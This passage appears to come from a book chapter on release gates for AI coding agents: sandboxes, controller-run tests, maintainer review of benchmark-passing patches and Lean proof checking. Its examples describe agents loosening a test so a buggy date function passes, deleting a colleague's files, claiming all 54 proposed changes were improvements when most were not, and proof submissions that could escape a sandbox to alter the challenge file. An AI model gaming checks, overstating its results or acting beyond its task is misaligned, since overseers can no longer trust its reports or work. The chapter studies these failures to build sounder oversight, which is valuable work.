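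Staging at least gives a reviewer specific changes to inspect. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a system for office documents, shows proposed changes in a form suited to each file, such as cells in a spreadsheet or slides in a presentation. This would help Ana's colleagues in accounting far more than a list of file names.

In Ana's task, Cordon would hold the message to her colleague and could stop it if the pasted log lines came from a source she had marked as private. It could also stop the deletion of the other files. The edits to the date function and its test would probably pass because they involve no secret or sensitive path, and the lineage graph would look the same whether or not the function handled leap years correctly. Chen and colleagues argue that Cordon can't distinguish two histories if its records of them are identical, and they don't claim that it establishes complete correctness.

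Validation can include checking the code itself. *Aegis OS* (2026), a newer system for coding agents, can run a verification command in the agent's shadow workspace before writing anything to the real project. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to the old name, the two edits don't overlap as text, but a compiler check finds the mismatch and the commit fails. If Ana chose `pytest` as her verification command, the loosened test would still pass, as it did under Sandlock.

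## Tests, reviewers and proof checkers as release gates

The verification command in Aegis OS is a simple *gate*. An agent works in a sandbox, and its result moves on only if a check passes. How much a pass is worth depends on which of three claims it supports:

- The work ran, so the program started, finished within its limits and produced the expected files.
- The work meets the stated test, so it gave the right outputs for the inputs that somebody wrote down.
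- The work is what people wanted.

A release gate can pass changes that people wouldn't want if they fully understood them, and block changes that they would. A sandbox can stop an agent from tampering with the check, but it can't make the set of changes that pass any closer to the set that people would want.

### Taking the verdict away from the agent

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a release gate where the agent controls only the change it proposes. A sandbox controller runs the change in a fresh environment and records what happens. A release controller then moves the change forward if the record meets conditions set in advance. The agent can't release its own work by writing "passed" in a status file or leaving out failed checks. Its announcement that it has finished only signals that there is work to check.

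For Ana's project, the conditions might be:

- Command: `pytest`
- Expected result: exit status 0, with 140 tests found
- Required file: a test report that isn't empty
- Time limit: 5 minutes
- Network: off

The exit status is the number a program returns when it ends, and 0 means success. Jarmak warns that a test runner can return 0 after finding no tests, which is why the conditions include a test count.

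A check can also fail because the machine ran out of memory or the test runner was missing. Jarmak gives these cases a separate verdict, *indeterminate*, which blocks the change until the controller repeats the check. As evidence that unreliable checks are a problem, Jarmak cites a study of 1,960 open-source Java projects. Developers reran 3.2% of builds on unchanged code, and about 68% of those builds gave a different result when rerun.

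The controller has to record every rerun. If a bad change passes by accident 10% of the time, a controller that runs the check up to five times will accept it with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The record also has to identify the exact version that was checked. If the agent edits one line afterwards, the edited version needs its own check.

Jarmak admits that the evidence for this design is thin, and much of the case for it rests on argument. The design can establish that the work ran and passed the stated test. Jarmak advises recording only the narrowest claim that a run supports, for example that a change is ready for further testing.

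### Fifty-four claimed improvements

Jarmak's best evidence against letting agents judge themselves comes from Park and Choi (2026). In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress*, an agent edited a sign-up page to make more visitors register. A fixed formula simulated the visitors, using features such as text length and the number of steps to calculate how many would sign up. The formula ran in a separate container on a network the agent couldn't reach. Park and Choi tested that isolation before every run by checking that the agent couldn't fetch a secret string stored there.

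The agent proposed six changes per run, and one of three gates decided whether to keep each change. With three runs for each gate, that made 54 changes. The agent claimed that all 54 were improvements, but 56% of them left sign-ups unchanged or lower. Park and Choi's rates correspond to these counts:

| Who decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Average peak sign-ups | Average final sign-ups |
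|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the page and the changes | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The error counts in the last row are zero by definition, because that gate accepted a change exactly when sign-ups rose.

Sign-ups started at about 33. When the agent judged its own work, sign-ups peaked at 95 on average and then fell by 19%. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three, which included a customer testimonial, lowered them to 91.

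The agent's own verdict governed only 18 of the 54 changes, though Jarmak's short summary gives the impression that it governed all of them. Jarmak grades the evidence as strong within this setup, while Park and Choi call their study an exploratory pilot. They had not formally frozen their plan before starting, and three runs per gate is very few.

The stronger model had instructions to demand evidence and reject changes by default. It still accepted some unhelpful changes and rejected some helpful ones, because nothing it could read showed how the visitors would respond. On another task, the page showed whether it met the requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same model accepted no unhelpful changes there, while half of the changes the agent accepted on its own verdict achieved nothing.

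The formula was invented, so the stronger model's ideas about web pages might have worked better with real visitors. We therefore can't infer much about AI reviewers in general from the model's error rates. Comparing the two tasks is more informative, because the same model succeeded only when it could see the relevant facts.

Measuring the outcome can also miss a change's drawbacks. In one case, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and this counted as an improvement because sign-ups rose. The stronger model had rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts, and a real company might well have rejected it too.

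### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

Software tests are also a measurement, and METR compared them with the judgment of *maintainers*, the people who decide which changes enter a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. One of the projects was `pytest`, the test runner Ana uses. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes without being told who or what had written it.

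The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for inconsistency between reviewers, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Scores based on their decisions were about 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. METR also showed the maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid patch. In this sample, the tests were a good basis for stopping patches but a poor one for merging them.

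The maintainers chose among three main reasons for refusing a patch:

- It didn't solve the problem.
- It broke other code.
- The code was poor, for example too long or out of line with the project's conventions.

The Decoder emphasizes that many rejections were for functional errors rather than style. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

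The one-half figure is probably too pessimistic for current agents. The newest model METR tested came out in 2025, and the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the agents.

A gate's errors can also accumulate when an agent keeps changing the same program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of accepted updates can raise a time-limited test score from 0 to *k* while the number of tasks the program actually solves falls from 2*k* to *k*. For example, suppose a program solves 20 tasks, but all of them too slowly to count, so its score is 0. Each update speeds up one solution enough to count but breaks another. After ten updates the score is 10, but the program solves only 10 tasks. This can happen without any cheating, and an occasional test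 with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

### Reviewers and the volume of agent code

A person reading a change can notice problems that no test covers, but agents write code faster than people can read it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need* (2026) cites figures showing that in 806 open-source projects that adopted the Cursor agent, developers added 281% more lines in the first month, although the gain faded after two months. It also cites a 91% rise in the time spent reviewing each *pull request* (a set of changes proposed for merging) in teams that used AI heavily.

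*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) compares agents' pull requests with those written by people. Agents' requests get less review time and fewer comments, even per changed line, and projects merge them several times faster. This doesn't contradict the 91% figure, which compares teams rather than authors. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that agents' requests tend either to merge at once or to go through repeated revisions and fail, so some of the fast merges may be easy changes rather than careless approvals.

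It is also unclear whether Ana counts as an independent reviewer. She does if the agent is the author, but if the agent is her tool, she is reviewing her own work. *3100 Opinions* shows that independent review has become more common by the first definition and has declined sharply by the second. Clark and Wilson intended separation of duties to keep people from certifying their own changes. Ana wrote the request, so if she misunderstood the bug, she may well accept a patch based on the same misunderstanding.

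*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out that if a person has to read every line, agents can deliver no more than people can read. It recommends matching the review to the risk of the change. A correction to a help page might need only automatic checks, while a change to billing would also need a person who knows the billing system. People also pay less attention as they have more to review, as happened with Anthropic's permission prompts.

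*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, while agents can check every file almost immediately. This argument is plausible for faults that are visible in the code. Park and Choi cite a study in which an AI judge was highly effective at detecting agents that gamed coding tests, and such a judge would probably notice Ana's loosened test. But the argument holds only if people catch very little that agents miss. An AI reviewer can't determine which date format Ana's customers use unless somebody has written it down.

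### A read-only copy and a manual fetch

Ana can review the agent's work more safely if it stays out of her project until she has read it. Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, arranges this with a virtual machine and ordinary Git commands:

1. The host makes the project readable, but not writable, inside the sandbox.
2. The agent *clones* the project, which gives it a separate copy to edit.
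3. The agent saves its work on branches of that copy.
4. At the end of the day, a person *fetches* the branches. Git keeps them separate from the person's own.
5. The person merges a branch, picks individual changes from it or leaves it alone.

The transfer is one-way in that the agent can't write to the original, so it can't delete Ana's files, add a task to her editor's settings or change her Git hooks. Fetching doesn't copy hooks either. Sandlock commits a command's changes by default when the command succeeds, but here a passing test doesn't transfer any changes to the original.

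This protection ends when Ana merges the agent's branch. It can end earlier if she switches her project folder to that branch to inspect it, because her editor will then read the agent's files. She can avoid this by viewing the differences without switching branches.

Everything else depends on how well she reads, and an agent may produce a lot to read in a day. Winninger tested what makes reviewing easier, using a small language model as the reviewer. He planted 11 faults in about 500 lines of Python, and the project's tests detected none of them. One version of the code had strict types and rules written beside the functions they governed, while the other had looser types and rules in a separate file. In half of the trials, the reviewer also received documentation about related code.

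| Version of the code | Without extra documentation | With extra documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Looser types, rules in a separate file | 6 of 11 found | 9 of 11 found |
| Strict types, rules beside the code | 9 of 11 found | 10 of 11 found |

One faulty function counted results by category but worked only on sorted input. The test data happened to be sorted, so the tests passed. The reviewer found the fault only in the version with a note beside the function saying the input could come in any order. A note about February 29 above Ana's date function might help her similarly.

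The experiment is small, and Winninger calls it preliminary. In an earlier trial with eight faults, the reviewer looked at each function only once and found five faults in the looser, undocumented code but four in the strict, documented code. How a reviewer works may matter as much as the code's style, and a person may not respond like a small model.

### What a proof checker can settle

If a requirement can be stated mathematically, a release gate can rely on proof instead of testing. A proof about a date function can cover every date, while tests check only a few. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its small *kernel* checks that every step of a proof follows from accepted axioms. This check doesn't depend on trusting whoever wrote the proof, so it is well suited to work by an AI.

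On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. It concerns a function called zeta, written ζ, and it fits on one line:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

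The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. They used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof because Lean source files can contain code that runs on the machine doing the checking.

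A gate for Lean proofs therefore also needs a sandbox. Lean's Comparator tool processes a submitted proof inside a sandbox called landrun and compares it with a *challenge file*, which contains the statement to prove. If the check succeeds, the submission proves that statement, uses only permitted axioms and has passed Lean's kernel, which decides whether the proof is valid. This guarantee assumes that the submission can't escape from landrun. Participants in a Lean community discussion note that a submission that escaped could alter the challenge file.

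The proof checker's kernel can't check whether the formal statement says what people meant. Lecture notes from MIT call this *specification risk* and leave that check to people. A file might define zeta incorrectly, or add a condition that makes the problem easy, and still pass. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* describes how the communities guarded against this by checking the wording of the problem and whether the proved theorem matched it.

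They could compare it with a trustworthy statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal version of the hypothesis for Mathlib sixteen months before the proof appeared. Other mathematicians had time to find mistakes in that version, and nobody could have adjusted it to fit Alpöge's proof. Ana's agent, in contrast, edited the function and its test during the same task.

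This is the strongest gate available, and for the Riemann hypothesis it settles nearly everything people wanted to know. They would also like to understand the proof, which Alpöge plans to simplify, but its correctness doesn't depend on that.

### Why most software has nothing comparable to prove

In an interview with The Peterman Post, Lean's creator says that Lean can verify whatever you can express in mathematics about your program. Ana might begin with a rule about two functions. *write* turns a date into text, and *read* turns the text back into a date:

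*read*(*write*(*d*)) = *d*, for every valid date *d*

This rule would accept a function that reads "February 29, 2100" as a real date, because the rule covers only valid dates and 2100 isn't a leap year. Ana needs a second rule that *read* must reject any text that *write* couldn't have produced from a valid date. Even with both rules, the two functions could put the month first when her customers put the day first. The proof would be correct, but the program would read 03/04/2026 as March 4 instead of April 3.

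To write a complete specification, Ana would have to find every such convention and update the specification as they change. For most programs, nobody has done this. Much of what people want from the software exists only in customers' habits and colleagues' memories.

Proofs about programs have also been hard to maintain. According to a June presentation by Lean (2026), proofs about whole programs in Z3, an earlier automatic prover, were too brittle because minor edits to the code broke them. AI may make these repairs much easier, but it can't look up requirements that nobody has written down.

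Some software does come with a specification, because it must behave exactly like something that already exists. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a project in which AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook into Lean. A tool generated the definition of a correct translation, with no human judgment in individual cases. The models produced verified translations of 97% of the statements on their own. Similarly, if Ana wanted a faster version of a working date function, the old function could serve as the specification. But hers is broken, so matching it would preserve the bug.

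### The date function at each gate

The table shows which of five possible faults in the agent's work each gate would catch. The proof column assumes that Ana has written both date rules and that the proof covers the code that runs.

| Fault | Agent's own verdict | `pytest` with the agent's tests | Original tests, run by a controller | Ana reads the changes | Proof of both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
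| The function crashes on ordinary dates | Unreliable | Yes, if a test calls it | Yes, if a test calls it | Perhaps | Yes |
| The function still has the original bug, and the agent loosened the test | Unreliable | No | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the bug breaks a rule |
| The function accepts February 29, 2100, which no test tries | Unreliable | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| The agent deleted recordings that a colleague needs | Unreliable | Only if a test uses them | Only if a test uses them | Yes, if she checks the deletions and knows who needs them | No |
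| The function puts the month first, but customers put the day first | Unreliable | Only if a test covers it | Only if a test covers it | Only if she knows what customers write | Only if a rule fixes the order |

The controller's tests should run first because the agent can't choose them, as it can in its own test run, and because running them takes little effort. They would catch the crash and the original bug before Ana spends any time on them. A proof would help mainly with the leap-year fault, and for an ordinary date function, testing every day over a few centuries would probably take less work and be nearly as good.

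Ana's own reading is most useful for the deletions and the date order, because whether they are right depends on people outside the project. She could ask her colleague about the recordings before she merges. If nobody she asks knows how the customers write dates, the wrong order will pass every gate, and she will find out when a delivery due on April 3 arrives a month early.
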